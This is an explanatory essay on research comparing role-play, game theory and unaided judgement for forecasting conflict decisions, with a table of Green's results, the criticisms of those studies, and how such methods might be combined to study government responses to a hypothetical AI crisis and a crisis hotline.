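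In 1999 New Zealand's government split its remaining electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies to predict how they would behave in the new market. The players' behaviour contradicted the executives' beliefs so strongly that the executives ignored the result. One of Contact's managers later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future", and the company suffered for ignoring it.

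*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Kesten Green, 2002) compares how well role-play, game theorists and unaided judgement predict decisions in real conflicts. Green disguised most of the conflicts and gave everyone a list of possible decisions. The people using unaided judgement, mostly students, read about a conflict and picked the most likely decision. The game theorists did the same by email, with no time limit. The role-players, also mostly students, each received a role and met in groups to act out the conflict, usually for an hour or less. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

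Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and combined the results. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts:

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners argue over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
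| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company resists a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree about investing in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee challenges her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria come close to war over water in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
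| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts. If role-play and the game theorists were equally accurate, this would happen about once in 256 times. Before hearing the results, 77 people interested in conflicts gave median accuracy estimates of 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play.

Combining forecasts also improved accuracy. The most common role-play decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common choice. Organisers who run a scenario only once may therefore lose much of the method's value.

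*Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) found that people who imagined the roles in a conflict made forecasts only slightly more accurate than chance. Naval postgraduate students who imagined the roles were correct 31 per cent of the time and undergraduates 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for chance and 60 per cent for groups that acted out the roles. The benefit seems to come from the interaction, as Schelling's defence of games would suggest.

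### Criticism of the studies

The most serious criticism of Green's study is that the game theorists he tested may not have used game theory. He found no evidence that they built formal models. Students read the game theorists' descriptions of their methods and rated how far they had applied game theory on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 2.2. Forecasts from people who showed more knowledge of game theory were correct 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those who showed less, but the difference could easily be chance. The game theorists were also a small group of volunteers. Of the 558 people Green first approached, 21 provided forecasts.

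Green replies that the game theorists knew what he was testing and would presumably have built models if they had thought models would help. This fairly defends his practical advice about whom to ask, but it doesn't show how well a carefully built model would do. He accepts that a study requiring such a model would settle the question.

Other commentators suspected that he had chosen conflicts unsuited to game theory, so he added three of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. On these three, game theorists' accuracy rose to 39 per cent, but role-play was still more accurate, at 63 per cent.

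Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that the original study had favoured game theory. One of its six conflicts concerned a drug company's board, with no opponent present. Game theorists did very well on it, and without it their accuracy fell from 37 per cent to 28, about the same as chance. This supports using role-play when parties interact, but also suggests that experts may do well when there is no such interaction.

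According to Wright's commentary, Gary Bolton objected that designers need some game theory to set up a role-play. Designers do have to decide who the parties are and what they want, but the material for these conflicts came mostly from news reports, interviews and a television documentary, so a formal model was evidently not necessary. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green maintained that none of the commentators' concerns undermined his preference for role-play.

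The evidence still has two weaknesses. People who already knew how the conflict had ended wrote most of the lists of possible decisions, and choosing from a short list is much easier than predicting without one. The evidence also comes largely from Green and Armstrong, who both recommend role-play. In 2005 Green could find no comparison of this kind by anyone else.

### Would the result hold for an AI crisis?

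Role-play may be well suited to predicting how governments would act in an AI crisis. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) reports that role-play predicts best when two conflicting parties respond to large changes, and a sudden AI incident between two governments would fit that description. Role-play also needs no close precedent, unlike methods that reason from similar past cases. In related tests, experts who systematically compared a conflict with earlier ones were right 45 per cent of the time, but they would have far fewer similar cases to draw on in a crisis over AGI.

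The conflicts in the studies were, however, more familiar than an AI crisis would be. A student can easily imagine wanting higher pay, and even in the dispute between Iraq and Syria, everyone understood what a dam does. In an AI exercise, the scenario's author may be wrong about what the system can do or how quickly it spreads. The players could then accurately predict how governments would respond to a situation that never occurs.

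Of the eight conflicts, the water dispute most resembles a crisis between Washington and Beijing, but it also provides the weakest evidence that role-play predicts better than expert analysis. Nine of ten role-plays were correct, compared with six of eight game theorists, but the difference means very little with so few forecasts. The students' ability to predict the decision of two Middle Eastern dictatorships is encouraging, though this is only one case.

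Wright also asks whether anyone can learn to make good judgements in a given field. He cites a review of 20 studies that found good performance by experts in only six, including studies of weather forecasting and bridge. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on AGI crises. An expert's confidence should therefore count for little, both in forecasting and in judging the moves in a wargame.

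The studies also measure how well people predict a decision, which is simpler than what officials want to know, namely how much a policy such as the hotline would change that decision. A role-play that was right 62 per cent of the time could still be wrong about the hotline's effect if its mistakes were more common in games with a hotline than in games without one. The evidence is a good reason to prefer acting out an AI crisis to asking a few experts what would happen, but it doesn't justify assuming that role-play would be right 62 per cent of the time about AI.

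### Choosing and combining methods

The best method depends on which part of the hotline question officials need to answer first:

| Question | Best method | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the two sides have any reason to hold back? | Game theory | Players, options and payoffs | Equilibria and the conditions for them | Invented payoffs decide the answer |
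| Could one office's reaction spread to others? | Agent-based model | A rule for each kind of office | A range of outcomes over many runs | Invented rules look like observed behaviour |
| How much does a slow response matter? | System dynamics | Feedback loops, rates and delays | Changes over time | An average hides the people who matter |
| How likely is it that a government will use the line by 2028? | Delphi panel or tournament | A precise question and informed people | A probability, with reasons | Past experience misleads |
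| Can the staff send and receive an alert? | Drill | A procedure and a standard | Times and errors | Leaders refuse to use a system that works |
| How would people interpret a warning? | Wargame | A scenario, roles, players and a way to judge moves | Decisions, arguments and surprises | Players or facts differ from the real case |

Analysts can use these methods in sequence, with the results of one improving the assumptions of another. They could start with the two-by-two game, which takes an afternoon and identifies what matters most, such as whether striking first is an advantage and whether a message contains evidence. They could then run a wargame with those features and record when players call the other side, what they say and whether the other side believes them.

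Modellers could turn the behaviour they saw in a wargame into rules, then run the model thousands of times with different delays and levels of trust. Forecasters could estimate how likely the conditions that matter in the models are, such as both governments staffing their hotline around the clock by the end of 2027. Once the governments have agreed on a procedure, their staff can practise it.

Agreement between the steps supports a conclusion only if they draw on different sources. If the game, the scenario and the computer model all use the analyst's guess about trust, that guess alone may lead all three to the same conclusion. The team should record where each assumption came from and replace it with later results. For instance, if a drill shows that Beijing needs three hours to find an interpreter, the American players in the next wargame should have to wait three hours for a reply.
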